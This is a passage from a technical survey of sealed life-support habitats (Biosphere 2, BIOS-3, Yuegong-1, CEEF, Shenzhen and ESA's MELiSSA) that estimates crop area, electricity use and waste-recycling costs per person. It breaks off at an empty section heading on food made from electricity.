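Dempster puts average electricity use inside the enclosure at 700 kW, with a peak of 1,500 kW. An earlier table by Nelson and colleagues gives an average of 800 kW inside and another 1,200 kW for support outside. Combining the two sources gives these averages:

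| | Whole facility (kW) | Per person, crew of eight (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used inside | 700–800 | 88–100 |
| Electricity for outside support | 1,200 | 150 |
| Heat supplied by hot water | 1,390 | 174 |
| Heat removed by cold water | 5,560 | 694 |
| Sunlight entering | 1,670 | 208 |

Electricity use was about 240 to 250 kW per person, roughly 2,400 times metabolic power. Gas-fired boilers supplied additional energy as hot water. The electricity for pumps and chillers is already counted in the rows above the heat removed, so the heat removed is not a further energy input. The figure for heat removed also exceeds the sunlight, electricity and hot-water heat combined, which looks too high for a yearly average, so it may describe only the warmer months.

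Fans probably used much of the electricity inside. Zabel, who managed the construction and later joined the second crew, describes 26 air handlers with 60-horsepower blowers. Together, the blowers would draw nearly 1,200 kW at full power.

The energy centre burned natural gas in its generators and boilers, at a cost of about $1 million a year, or $125,000 per resident. Biosphere 2 recycled nearly all of the water inside it, but the energy centre's cooling towers evaporated an average of 400,000 litres a day outside, or 50,000 litres per resident.

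If a power cut stopped the cooling, the crew would have had 20 minutes before plants suffered damage, according to Greg Stanley and Associates. The energy centre had a connection to the public grid and three generators with a combined capacity of 5,250 kW. It also had a tank of chilled water and salts that could absorb 54 GJ of heat, enough for about an hour and a half at peak demand.

More recent figures are somewhat lower. Biosphere 2's *Energy and Water*, a page from the research facility that now occupies the site, lists 6 million kWh of electricity a year for the building and 5 million for the energy centre. Together they average 1,256 kW, which would be 157 kW per person for a crew of eight, though the building is no longer sealed. The page also attributes about a third of peak heating, cooling and sunlight to the wing that used to hold the farm. If electricity use divides the same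 way, the farm wing would use 50 to 80 kW per person.

Lamps would have needed less outside energy than Biosphere 2 used. At today's efficiency, they could replace all the sunlight that reached each person's 250 m² of farm with about 18 kW of electricity. The sunlight itself required no outside energy, but it entered through thousands of square metres of sealed glass in a desert, so cooling the habitat took a great deal of energy.

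Generating 250 kW per person would take 2.5 hectares of solar farm, at the 10 watts per square metre that Lovat and colleagues estimate. This is about 80 times the area of crops needed to feed that person.

### How much lower the cost could be

Biosphere 2 showed that about 310 m² of soil, in half of Arizona's sunlight and without ordinary pesticides, can feed an adult modestly. It gives a much looser upper bound on the energy a person needs, because so much of the equipment served the wild biomes and the glass enclosure. A cooler site would need less cooling but might have darker winters, and that trade-off can't be measured with only one building. Two runs are also too few to separate the effects of cloud, pests and inexperience, because only the first lasted through a winter and the second began with better lighting, more planting space and new crop varieties.

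Most of the evidence comes from people who built Biosphere 2 or lived in it. The Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014) reports "no major operational setbacks" in the first run, even though the managers had to inject oxygen during its second winter. The food records are more trustworthy because they are based on daily weighing and show that the farm missed its target. Silverstone and Nelson thought that with careful management the farm could eventually feed ten people, at 200 m² each, but the second run ended too early to test this.

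Recent designs use much less space. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) allows about 50 m² of lamp-lit crops per person in a settlement of 1,000, with a range of 30 to 100 m² depending on crops, light and diet. The lamps would use an average of 6.7 kW per person, nearly all of which would become heat. Biosphere 2's farm wing received about 67 kW of sunlight per person, which meant ten times as much heat to remove. A farm under an opaque, insulated roof can therefore use less outside energy than a sunlit one, even though it needs electricity for its lamps.

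## BIOS-3, Yuegong-1 and other habitats lit by lamps

Since the 1970s, crews in Russia, Japan and China have lived for weeks or months in sealed buildings where lamps supplied most or all of the crops' light. Their harvest records show how much planted area a person needs when crops get strong light all year. There is much less evidence about electricity use, because the only published total is for BIOS-3, the habitat at Krasnoyarsk.

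### From algae to wheat

The Krasnoyarsk researchers began with algae. In 1965 they sealed one person in a 12 m³ chamber, Bios-1, and piped the air through a culture of *Chlorella*, a single-celled green alga. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) reports that three 6 kW xenon lamps lit 8 m² of algae, which kept up with one person's breathing. That is 18 kW for oxygen alone, near the low end of the 10 to 100 kW that designers estimated in the same decade.

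Algae are hardy, since a whole culture can regrow from one surviving cell, but they make poor food. *Chlorella* contains almost no carbohydrate and is hard to make edible, and people who ate a lot of it became ill. In 1968 the team added a small room of wheat and vegetables, which took over about a quarter of the air purification. The team finished BIOS-3 in 1972.

BIOS-3 is an underground box of welded stainless steel, 14 m long, 9 m wide and 2.5 m high, with a volume of 315 m³. It cost about 1 million roubles (roughly $1 million at the time), not counting labour. The crew lived in one of its four equal compartments. At first, two of the others held crops and the fourth held tanks of algae. The team later converted the algae compartment into a third plant room, which brought the planted area to 63 m².

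Each plant room had 20 xenon lamps of 6 kW, which stayed on day and night. At full power, the lamps in all three rooms would use 360 kW. This is consistent with the total for the whole facility, which both Salisbury and colleagues and the Institute of Biophysics's *BIOS-3* give as about 400 kW. A hydroelectric plant on the Yenisei supplied the electricity, and water from the same river carried away the heat.

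Crews lived in BIOS-3 for three long runs:

- In the winter of 1972–73, two men and a woman lived there for six months. For the first two months, two plant rooms supplied their oxygen and about a fifth of their calories. The team then closed off one plant room and used the algae for oxygen instead.
- In the winter of 1976–77, a crew of three men tested how much food the habitat could grow. The run lasted four months, and one of the men left before the end. A 90-day, three-person stretch that was probably part of this run regenerated 48% of the food by dry weight.
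- From November 1983 to April 1984, two men lived there for five months with crops in all three plant rooms.

### What the third run grew and what it imported

The third run has the best food records. Wheat took up 40 of the 63 m² and produced 496 g of grain a day, close to the planned 520 g. Chufa, a sedge with oily tubers that the team chose as the main source of fat, produced only half of what they expected. Potatoes produced 22 g a day instead of 250 g, probably because they need a dark period to form tubers and the lamps never went off.

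The BIOS-3 crews ate what the farm produced, along with freeze-dried meat that came in through an airlock once a month. The designers hardly considered a vegetarian diet, which Salisbury and colleagues attribute to Siberians' insistence on eating meat. The crews' weights stayed within 830 g of their starting weights, whereas members of Biosphere 2's first crew initially lost about 10 kg each.

Their paper also sets out what the habitat would have needed each day without recycling and what it needed with it:

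| | Needed without recycling (g per day) | Brought in with recycling (g per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 10,829 | 0 |
| Oxygen | 1,283 | 0 |
| Dry food | 924 | 208 |
| Mineral salts for the crops | – | 350 |
| Table salt, hygiene products and water filters | 38 | 40 |
| **Total** | **13,074** | **598** |

The original table gives these amounts per person, but they probably cover both men. Someone who used 1,283 g of oxygen a day would be burning well over 4,000 kcal. The harvest records also fit a crew of two. The whole farm produced 642 g of dry wheat, chufa and peas a day, plus 1.3 kg of fresh vegetables, which is close to the 716 g of dry food that the table implies. If the table does cover both men, each needed about 110 kg of supplies a year.

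The farm therefore grew 77% of the food by dry weight. Closure was 95%, but mostly because of water. Imports equalled 27% of the crew's needs other than water, and more than half of those imports were fertiliser. The crew fed their urine to the wheat, but they dried and stored their faeces. They burned the straw, which returned its carbon dioxide to the air, but they did not return the ash to the nutrient solution. As a result, the system retained only about 20% of its minerals and about 40% of its nitrogen.

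### Why BIOS-3 used so much electricity

The designers projected how much area and light each person would need as the farm took over more of the diet. All three cases assume that the system regenerates all of the oxygen and water:

| Share of food grown | Planted area per person (m²) | Photosynthetic light per person (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 56 | 8.5 |

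The middle row closely matches the third run, in which each man had 32 m² of crops. Growing the last fifth of the food would nearly double the area. Salisbury and colleagues link the increase to meat, since an animal can yield as little as a tenth of the food it eats. If the whole diet came from plants and took as much area per unit of food as the first 80%, one person would need about 38 m² and 5.8 kW of light.

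BIOS-3 used far more electricity than these figures. With two people inside, its 400 kW came to 200 kW per person, more than 20 times the 8.5 kW projected for full food supply. The main reason is that the projection counts only light that reaches the plants, and very little of the lamps' electricity reached them as light.

The light at plant level was 900 to 1,000 micromoles of photons per square metre per second. If this light carried as much energy per photon as sunlight, that is about 210 watts per square metre, or 6.6 kW over each man's share of the crops. At full power the lamps would have used 180 kW per man, so less than 4% of their electricity reached the crops as usable light. Xenon lamps give off much of their energy as infrared, and water flowing through glass jackets around the lamps carried away a lot of heat. Some of the visible light must also have fallen on walls and aisles.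 The share may have been a little higher than 4%, because the operators could brighten the lamps by changing the voltage and may not have run them at full power.

Current LED fixtures, at 3.3 micromoles per joule, could provide the same light with about 9 kW per man. The designers' full diet, which includes meat, would take 12 kW, and the all-plant version would take 8 kW. These figures exclude pumps and cooling.

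The crops also used the light poorly. BIOS-3's wheat received 82 moles of photons per square metre per day and produced about 0.15 g of grain per mole, compared with 0.40 g for Bugbee and Salisbury's brightly lit wheat in Utah. Only 35% of the BIOS-3 wheat was edible, compared with 44% in Utah. Excess carbon dioxide may also have reduced the wheat's yield. Its concentration in the second run ranged from 0.5 to just over 2%, and the Utah researchers later found that wheat yields best at about 0.12%.

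### Yuegong-1

Yuegong-1, in Beijing, used stacked shelves and LEDs from the start. In its first long test, in 2014, three people lived there for 105 days with half of the planned farm running. O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues (2026), in *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, put the planted area at 69 m², which they say was too little to absorb the carbon dioxide of three men but enough for one man and two women. The farm grew 55% of the food by dry weight. Shinohara and Yano, in *Past and Present of Space Farming*, say it grew enough food for 1.6 people, which works out at 43 m² for each person fully fed.

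The team then added a second plant cabin and ran the habitat for 370 days, from May 2017 to May 2018. Two groups of four took turns, the first staying for 60 days, the second for 200 and the first again for 110. The eight volunteers were healthy and aged 24 to 30. They worked eight hours a day, which included tending the crops, processing food and looking after the waste equipment.

By then the farm had 120 m² of crops on three-tier shelves and produced 73% of the food by dry weight. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the farm supplied all the plant foods the crew needed, so the imported food must have been mostly animal products and condiments. The crew also raised mealworms on leaves and treated straw, which gave them some animal protein.

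Fu and colleagues report an overall closure of 98.2%, with all the oxygen and water recycled. Because each person used 18.6 kg of water a day, closure would still have been about 96% if the crew had imported all their food.

Fu and colleagues report that the system recovered 99.7% of the urine and 67% of the solid waste, but these figures also need careful reading. The urine figure matches the share of its mass that the still recovered as water, 7.11 kg a day from 7.13 kg. The crew stored the residue, which would have held most of the salts. The solid waste figure means that microbes broke down two thirds of the straw, faeces and insect waste, which returned carbon dioxide to the crops. The crew used some of the remaining material as a growing medium for the plants and stored the rest. The crops also needed a solution of mineral salts, but the published results don't include how much fertiliser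 came from outside.

### Estimating Yuegong-1's power

The published results give the brightness of Yuegong-1's lamps but not its electricity use, which therefore has to be estimated. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* gives the same dimensions for both plant cabins, so suppose that each held half of the crops:

- In one cabin, the lamps stayed on all day and gave 300 to 800 micromoles per square metre per second. The middle of that range comes to about 48 moles per square metre per day.
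- In the other, the lamps were on for 12 hours a day and gave 250 to 800 micromoles. The middle of that range comes to about 23 moles per day.
- The whole farm would then have received about 4,200 moles a day, or 1,050 per person.
- At the 1.7 micromoles per joule of the best 2014 fixtures, the lamps would have used an average of 7.2 kW per person.

The result would be 3.8 kW if all the lamps had been at their dimmest settings and 10.6 kW if they had been at their brightest. The lower figure is implausible. The crew's supplies provided an average of about 2,070 kcal per person per day, and the 73% that was grown amounted to roughly 380 g of dry food. At the dimmest settings, the crops would have had to make almost 0.7 g of edible matter per mole of photons, well above the 0.5 g estimated for the best wheat in dim light. Even at 0.5 g, the lamps would have needed 5 kW.

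The water record supports a similar minimum. The plants gave off 724 litres of water a day, and evaporating that much takes about 5 kW per person. Unless the air conditioning recycled the heat, that energy had to come from the lamps or other equipment. The lamps therefore probably used between 5 and 11 kW per person.

The power for pumps, fans and cooling is harder to estimate. Miyajima allows 0.26 kW per square metre of floor, which for the 120 m² in Yuegong-1's plant cabins would add nearly 8 kW per person and bring the total to 13 to 18 kW. The allowance comes from a paper design, so the total could be wrong by several kilowatts either way. Even 18 kW is less than a tenth of what BIOS-3 used with two people inside.

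### Japan's CEEF and the Shenzhen test

Japan's Institute for Environmental Sciences built the Closed Ecology Experiment Facilities, or CEEF, between 1994 and 1999. The site is in the village of Rokkasho, near a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The institute wanted to learn how radioactive material, especially carbon-14, would pass from the air through crops and animals to people. According to *Outline of Material Circulation* (2009), two people and two goats lived in the CEEF for one to two weeks at a time in 2005 and 2006, and for up to four weeks in 2007. Three of the four plant chambers used only lamps for light, and the fourth also used daylight.

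The farm had 60 m² of rice, 30 m² each of soybeans and peanuts, and 30 m² of vegetables, a total of 75 m² per person. Tako reports in *Circulation of waste materials, water, CO2, and O2, and production of food* that the farm supplied more than 90% of the food for the people and goats in 2007. Shinohara and Yano report that it supplied at most 95% of the people's food. The goats needed little extra farmland because they ate straw, leaves, bran and peanut shells.

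CEEF relied on machines more than BIOS-3 did. Separators removed surplus oxygen from the farm's air and carbon dioxide from the living quarters, and stored each gas until the other side needed it. The institute also burned the waste, fed the resulting carbon dioxide to the crops and extracted potassium from the ash for the nutrient solution. This equipment must have increased electricity use, but the accounts of the runs give no total.

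CEEF came closest of these habitats to feeding its crew completely, but only for 28 days, much less time than rice takes to grow. The rice therefore came from plants already well grown, or harvested, when the crew went in. Planting in stages can provide such harvests continually, but a four-week run gives little evidence of whether they would continue for years.

The fourth habitat is in Shenzhen, in southern China. Three men and a woman lived there for 180 days in 2016, in the test whose oxygen and food figures appeared earlier. *Overview of 180-day integrated experiment on Controlled Ecological Life Support System (CELSS)* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives its closed volume as 1,049 m³, or 262 m³ per person, about twice as much as in Yuegong-1.

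*Growth and Biomass Yield of 25 Crops species in 180-day integrated experiment* (2017) gives the planted area as 195 m², although another published figure is 260 m². The farm supplied 1.66 kg of fresh fruit and vegetables a day throughout, plus 1.30 kg of dry grain and tubers a day in the last 60 days. Divided among four people, the grain and tubers would provide about 1,300 kcal per person per day, perhaps half of an adult's diet. Published figures for the share of food grown range from 55 to 70%. They may differ partly because of how each account treats the early months, when the staple crops were still growing and the crew relied more on stored food.

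Electricity use in the Shenzhen experiment is unknown, but the water record again gives a rough minimum. *Water management in a controlled ecological life support system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system collected about 917 litres of condensed water a day, nearly all of it from the plants. Evaporating that much water takes more than 6 kW per person.

### Plans and recent tests

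NASA kept four people in a chamber for 91 days in the 1990s, recycling all of their air and water but only part of their food and waste. It then started building BIO-Plex, a habitat where four people would live for a year with two farm modules of 80 m² each. Shinohara and Yano write that NASA cancelled it in the 2000s, when only the structure was complete. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, a review from August 2025, finds no plans to revive the programme and argues that China based its own programme on NASA's published designs.

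In a much smaller crewed test in October 2025, one researcher spent two weeks in a rebuilt test module at Biosphere 2 with 144 dwarf pea plants, according to the University of Arizona's *Biosphere 2's SAM to become testing ground for next-generation space habitats*. He harvested the peas on the eighth day so the team could compare carbon dioxide levels with and without them. The experiment measured air recycling, not food production. The university plans to test more crops through 2026 and use the results to work out how many square metres a crew needs.

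### Comparing the habitats

The table divides each habitat's planted area by the share of food it grew, to estimate the area that would feed one person completely.

| Run | People | Days | Planted area per person (m²) | Share of food grown | Area per person for all food (m²) | Electric power per person (kW) | Main imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, 1972–73 (crop figures for first two months) | 3 | 180 | 14 | 20% of calories | 68 | Up to 133 | Most food, fertiliser |
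| BIOS-3, 1976–77 | 3, later 2 | About 120 | Not given | 48% | – | Up to 200 | Meat and other food, fertiliser |
| BIOS-3, 1983–84 | 2 | About 150 | 32 | 77% | 41 | Up to 200 | Dried meat, fertiliser |
| Yuegong-1, 2014 | 3 | 105 | 23 | 55% | 42 | Not given | Nearly half of food |
| Shenzhen, 2016 | 4 | 180 | 49 | 55–70% | 70–89 | Over 6 (estimate) | A third or more of food |
| Yuegong-1, 2017–18 | 4 | 370 | 30 | 73% | 41 | 13–18 (estimate) | Animal foods, condiments |
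| CEEF, 2007 | 2 | Up to 28 | 75 | 90–95% | 79–83 | Not given | A little food |

The estimates for the later BIOS-3 run and both Yuegong-1 runs are all 41 or 42 m², despite different lamps and the decades between the projects. The agreement is partly luck, because diets and crops also differed. It also depends on the assumption that the missing quarter of the diet would take no more land per gram than the rest. Much of that quarter was meat, which supplied fat and protein, and the oil crops that could replace it produce less food per square metre than wheat. The estimate for CEEF is about 80 m² and involves less guesswork, because CEEF grew almost everything its crew ate, including the fat. Miyajima's lunar farm, which also relies on rice and soybeans, has the same planted area.

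People in these habitats also ate less than the lunar design assumes. Half of Yuegong-1's crew were women, and the average diet was about 2,070 kcal a day. Scaling its 41 m² of crops per person up to a diet of 2,650 kcal gives 53 m², close to the 50 m² that *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* allows. A complete diet grown under lamps therefore takes roughly 40 to 80 m² of crops per person, compared with about 310 m² in Biosphere 2. Because Yuegong-1 grew crops on stacked shelves, it had only 40 m² of floor per person, including the living quarters.

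By the estimate above, Yuegong-1's crops received an average of 35 moles of photons per square metre per day, less than half as much light as BIOS-3's, yet produced slightly more food per square metre. With current lamps, growing a full plant diet would take about 5 kW of lighting per person in Yuegong-1 and about 12 kW in BIOS-3. Yuegong-1's figure is close to the 4.3 to 5.3 kW calculated for Utah wheat, although its crew also grew vegetables and had to manage the farm from inside. If Miyajima's allowance for pumps, fans and cooling is about right, that equipment would use more electricity than current lamps in Yuegong-1.

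## MELiSSA: turning human waste back into food

BIOS-3 and Yuegong-1 stored part of their crews' waste and relied on mineral salts to feed their crops. The European Space Agency (ESA) wants to avoid both by turning all of a crew's waste back into oxygen, water and food. Its project is called MELiSSA (Micro-Ecological Life Support System Alternative). According to *MELiSSA Project* (Audas, 2025), the French company MATRA started it in 1987 with two Belgian partners, the nuclear research centre SCK CEN and Ghent University. Nearly 40 years later, rats still take the place of the crew, and the pilot plant's solid-waste reactor is not yet connected to the rest of the system.

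### An ecosystem in separate reactors

In a lake, some microbes break down dead matter, others convert the ammonia this releases, and algae and plants grow on the resulting nutrients, all in the same water. *MELiSSA* (Lasseur, Brunet and colleagues, 2010) describes how the project copied these processes but put each in its own vessel. Engineers can then measure what enters and leaves a vessel, describe it with equations, and adjust its light or feed. In soil like Biosphere 2's, the same processes run together and are much harder to control individually.

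ESA's *Closed Loop Compartments* lists what each vessel, or compartment, does:

| Compartment | Occupants | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat-loving bacteria | Break down faeces, straw and paper |
| 2 | Purple bacteria | Remove the dissolved carbon compounds |
| 3 | Two kinds of nitrifying bacteria | Turn ammonium into nitrate |
| 4a | Cyanobacteria | Make oxygen and some food |
| 4b | Crops | Make oxygen, clean water and most of the food |
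| 5 | Crew | Eat, breathe and produce waste |

Separation also has drawbacks. The liquid flowing from compartment 3 to 4a, for example, has to pass through three filters, because stray nitrifying bacteria would contaminate the cyanobacteria. The project's designers also hoped at first to use pure cultures throughout, since a single species is easier to model, but these broke down only a few per cent of the solid waste, so compartment 1 has to use a mixed community.

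### The path of a carbon atom

In compartment 1, bacteria ferment the crew's faeces and plant waste, such as potato stalks, without oxygen. Operators keep the reactor slightly acidic to suppress microbes that would make methane, which crops can't use. Some of the carbon comes out as carbon dioxide, which can go straight to the plants. Some ends up in dissolved fatty acids such as acetic acid, and some stays in undigested fibre. Frossard, Crain and colleagues (2024), in *Recycling nutrients from organic waste for growing higher plants*, cite an estimate that 15% of the carbon becomes carbon dioxide and 35% dissolves. The other half presumably stays in the solids.

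The dissolved carbon goes on to compartment 2, where, in the original design, a purple bacterium called *Rhodospirillum rubrum* uses light to build the fatty acids into its own cells. This cleans the liquid but releases hardly any carbon dioxide. The designers once planned for the crew to eat the bacteria, but germs from the faeces might get through the filters.

ESA's current design therefore replaces the purple bacteria with a microbial electrolysis cell. Bacteria on one electrode oxidise the fatty acids to carbon dioxide, while the other electrode produces hydrogen. Frossard and colleagues report that such a cell can remove 80 to 100% of the acids. The cyanobacteria and crops then take up the carbon dioxide and turn the carbon back into food for the crew.

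### The path of a nitrogen atom

Most of the nitrogen a person excretes is in urine, as urea, and bypasses the first two compartments. Microbes soon split urea into ammonia and carbon dioxide, which makes the urine alkaline enough for ammonia to escape as gas. Operators can prevent this by making fresh urine even more alkaline than this, which stops the microbes' enzyme from splitting urea. The nitrogen in faeces is mostly in protein, and compartment 1 converts up to 71% of the organic nitrogen it receives into ammonium.

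In compartment 3, one species of bacteria oxidises ammonium to nitrite and a second oxidises nitrite to nitrate. Together they carry out this reaction:

NH₄⁺ + 2 O₂ → NO₃⁻ + H₂O + 2 H⁺

Nitrite is toxic, so the second species must convert it to nitrate as fast as the first species produces it. Nitrate is a good fertiliser and does not evaporate. Crops and cyanobacteria use it to make protein, which returns the nitrogen to the crew.

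Converting the nitrogen in waste to nitrate uses little oxygen. Biosphere 2's first crew ate 73 g of protein per person per day, which contains about 12 g of nitrogen. Converting that much takes 55 g of oxygen, about 6% of what a person breathes in a day, and the plants release it again when they turn the nitrate into protein.

### What the pilot plant has run

The MELiSSA pilot plant is at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Its builders have connected the compartments a few at a time, with three rats as the crew:

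| Years | Compartments linked | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Cyanobacteria, rats | Air |
| 2017–18 | Nitrifying bacteria, cyanobacteria | Liquid |
| 2017–18 | Nitrifying bacteria, cyanobacteria, rats | Liquid between the first two, air between the last two |
| 2020–21 | Nitrifying bacteria, cyanobacteria, rats | As before, plus air to the nitrifying bacteria |
| 2023 | Crops, rats | Air |
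| 2023 | Crops, cyanobacteria, rats | Air |

*Integration of Nitrifying, Photosynthetic and Animal Compartments at the MELiSSA Pilot Plant* (Garcia-Gragera, Arnau and colleagues, 2021) gives detailed results for both 2017–18 tests. In the first, the nitrifying bacteria fed the cyanobacteria for 276 days and converted about 99% of the ammonium they received. The second added the rats and ran for 110 days. A controller measured the oxygen level in the rats' enclosure and brightened or dimmed the cyanobacteria's lamps to keep that level at a target. The researchers changed the target from 21% to 19%, then to 20% and back to 21%.

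The controller reached every target, but slowly. With the lamps off, the rats took 20 to 30 hours to breathe the oxygen down from 21 to 19%. Raising it by one percentage point at full brightness took 8 to 20 hours. At each target, the oxygen level rose and fell slightly as the rats slept and woke. Carbon dioxide stayed between 1.2 and 1.6%, except when a fault in the gas flow pushed it to 1.8%. That is at least 28 times the outdoor level, but within the range people breathed in BIOS-3's second run. The rats remained healthy.

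Nitrite built up three times in the second test. Two of the peaks followed routine cleaning, when operators removed surplus bacteria from the reactor. The reactor took six days to recover from the first of these. The third peak came when the researchers fed the reactor more ammonium than it could handle, and it recovered once they reduced the feed.

These tests show that a controller can keep a small biological air supply stable for months, but they don't show waste turning into food. The rats ate commercial feed, the nitrogen came from ammonium sulphate, and nobody returned the rats' droppings or urine to the system. The carbon the rats breathed out ended up in edible cyanobacteria, but the rats didn't eat them.

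The tests were also small. The project's goal is for the plant to make 20 to 40% of one person's food and all of their oxygen, which it puts at 840 g a day. In the 110-day test, the cyanobacteria produced at most 3.8 g of oxygen an hour, or about 91 g a day. At that rate, one person would need about nine such reactors.

Adding crops in 2023 revealed other limits. High carbon dioxide affected how much oxygen the crops produced, and very bright light reduced photosynthesis in the cyanobacteria. The crop chamber has 5 m² of lettuce and kale, but the habitats described earlier needed 40 to 80 m² to feed one person fully. Solid waste and a full food supply are therefore the largest parts of the loop still to be closed.

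### Plans to 2040

The project's strategy for 2025–2040 puts solid waste last, after recycling air, recovering water and nutrients from urine, and growing some fresh food. In the medium term, the project aims to recover water from solid waste. Modelling and controlling the waste's full breakdown is a long-term aim. The strategy also calls for a ground test of the whole loop with up to one person, or an equivalent, inside.

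Agencies rate technologies from 1, a basic idea, to 9, proven in use. In 2025 Audas rated the units that ESA is preparing for space as follows:

- The cyanobacteria reactor and a unit for growing tubers were at 4.
- The urine reactors were at 3.
- The equipment for compacting, stabilising and breaking down solid waste was between 2 and 4.

Audas expects the first deep-space habitat to rely on upgraded space station machines, with biological units added. The pace of further work on flight equipment depends on whether space agencies agree on missions that need it.

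The pilot plant is connecting nitrifying bacteria, cyanobacteria, crops and rats in a single loop, according to its page *MELiSSA Pilot Plant* (2023). Godia, one of its researchers, reports that the plant is also switching from artificial feed to human urine. As of November 2026, the MELiSSA Foundation's *FAQ* lists nine experiments flown in space and two in preparation, one on plants and one on urine. The foundation says its slow progress is deliberate, because most earlier projects underestimated the time and effort required and had to stop. NASA is also testing waste treatment, and in June 2026 it sent a mobile wastewater unit to the University of North Dakota, according to WaterTechOnline's *NASA to test wastewater treatment system for long-duration space missions* (2026).

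### A loop that closes on paper

In *Stoichiometric model of a fully closed bioregenerative life support system*, Vermeulen and colleagues (2023) modelled a complete MELiSSA loop that supplies six people with 3,000 kcal each per day, 90% from crops and 10% from cyanobacteria. They wrote a balanced chemical equation for each process and sized the compartments so that every output became an input somewhere else. Twelve of the 14 compounds had no losses. The losses of oxygen and carbon dioxide were about 2 mg each per person per day, probably because of rounding.

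The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The model assumes that compartment 1 digests all of its waste, although experiments have reached only about 70%. It also sets no limit on space and tracks only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, leaving out phosphorus, sulphur and salt, which cause much of the trouble in practice. Vermeulen and colleagues themselves write that no real system can be completely closed.

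In the model, most of the solid waste comes from the crops. Each person eats 675 g of dry crops a day, and because half of every plant is inedible, the farm produces another 675 g of straw and other residue. Faeces add only about 30 g. Supplying all the food therefore depends mainly on recycling straw. The crops soon run short of carbon dioxide unless the straw's carbon returns to the air.

### What waste treatment costs

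The model covers matter but not energy or equipment, so the energy and equipment needed per person have to be estimated from the separate parts. Nitrification needs very little space. The pilot plant's 7-litre reactor could convert nearly 10 g of nitrogen a day, so about 9 litres would be enough for the 12 g that one person excretes. Real urine might need a larger reactor, because its salt slows the bacteria.

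Frossard and colleagues report that adding the electrolysis cell could raise the share of waste carbon recovered as carbon dioxide from 15% to 40%. The cell would also use little power. Recovering the extra carbon from 700 g of dry waste a day would take about 30 watts, assuming the cell runs at 1 volt.

A harsher method, supercritical water oxidation, breaks waste down in water above 374°C, at about 220 times atmospheric pressure. If the waste is mixed with nine times its weight of water, heating the mixture takes about 180 watts without heat recovery. The experiments used hydrogen peroxide to supply the oxygen, and completely oxidising 700 g of straw would take about 1.8 kg of it. Making that much by electrolysis at 2 volts would take about another 230 watts, assuming no losses.

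Even this method would therefore use around 400 watts per person, not counting pumps and controls. Growing the food under current lamps would use roughly 5 kW. These estimates are rough, but the one for waste treatment would have to be more than ten times too low for it to use as much electricity as farming.

The cyanobacteria use more power than the waste reactors. The pilot plant lights its reactor with 350 halogen lamps of 20 watts each, which draw 7 kW at full power. The size of the glass tubes suggests that only about 400 watts reaches the culture as light. At the efficiency measured with the rats, making one person's oxygen would take 2 to 2.6 kW of light, which current lamps would need roughly 3 to 4 kW of electricity to produce.

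A farm that grows all of a crew's food already makes enough oxygen, so cyanobacteria would add little except a faster way to correct the air. They can't replace the crops either. Lasseur and colleagues explain that microbial food is rich in nucleic acids, which the body turns into uric acid, and too much uric acid is harmful.

### Why the last few per cent cost most

Each treatment step removes the material that breaks down most easily and leaves the rest for the next. Frossard and colleagues give the share of carbon that successive methods have recovered, or could recover, as carbon dioxide. The last column applies those shares to 700 g of dry waste a day, which contains about 113 kg of carbon a year:

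| Treatment | Carbon recovered as carbon dioxide | Carbon lost (kg per person per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Compartment 1 alone | 15% | 96 |
| With an electrolysis cell | Up to 40% | 68 |
| With an electrolysis cell and chemical oxidation | Up to 85% | 17 |
| Supercritical water oxidation | Over 90% | Under 11 |

Going from 40% to 85% saves 51 kg of carbon a year, while going from 98% to 100% would save only about 2 kg. The remaining waste is also the hardest to treat because much of it is plant fibre stiffened with lignin, which few microbes can digest. Yuegong-1 had the same difficulty in 2014, when it broke down 41% of its solid waste.

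Harsh treatment also creates new problems. In the supercritical tests, much of the phosphorus, potassium, calcium and iron settled out inside the reactor instead of leaving in the liquid, so crops could not use it. The outflow also contained more chromium than the waste had, probably because the reactor was releasing it. Someone would have to recover the minerals, remove the chromium and eventually replace the worn parts.

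Salt, by contrast, passes through the loop too easily. People need sodium and chloride, but most crops need hardly any. If 5 g of salt a day reached a 500-litre tank of plant nutrients and none left it, the tank would hold nearly 4 g per litre after a year. Simple methods of removing sodium also remove potassium, which crops need. A newer method removes 98% of the sodium and leaves the nutrients, but nobody knows how well it removes chloride. Growers could also start with beans, which tolerate little salt, and switch to wheat and beet as salt builds up.

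Giving the crops exactly the nutrients they lack requires measuring each one separately. Frossard and colleagues describe compact optical sensors that last only 50 hours for potassium and 30 hours for calcium. Other sensors have worked for a month, but reliable long-term sensors don't yet exist for every nutrient. Recycling the last few per cent therefore mostly requires more equipment and upkeep, and little extra electricity.

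### When to store waste instead

An extra recycling step is worthwhile if it saves more weight in supplies than its equipment and spare parts add. Suppose a machine weighs 200 kg per person, needs 5 kg of parts a year and raises carbon recovery from 85 to 90%. It would replace about 21 kg of imported carbon dioxide a year, so it would take about 13 years to save as much weight as the machine and its parts add. If it instead raised recovery from 98 to 100%, this would take about 60 years.

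A crew with no resupply could also carry a reserve. Vermeulen and colleagues suggest calculating what builds up in the loop and storing enough material to make up for it. At 98% recovery, the carbon lost over 70 years would be about 160 kg per person, or twice the weight of the astronaut assumed in NASA's planning figures.

Storing waste is much easier to justify on Earth than in space because deliveries are cheap. An operator who wanted only to keep people alive could burn the straw and import mineral salts, as BIOS-3 did, and skip most of MELiSSA's reactors. At BIOS-3's rate, each person would need about 4.5 tonnes of salts over 70 years.

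## Food made from electricity without plants

Growing a person's food under lamps takes more than ten times as much electricity as treating their waste, so replacing the crops would save the most energy. The leading candidate to replace them is hydrogen-oxidising bacteria, which build their cells from carbon dioxide and get their energy from hydrogen instead of light. In theory, they could supply a person's calories with 0.75 to 1.5 kW of electricity, whereas wheat under today's lamps needs 4 to 5 kW. But nobody has yet lived mainly on these bacteria, and the products now on sale contain too much protein to be a staple.

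### From water to powder

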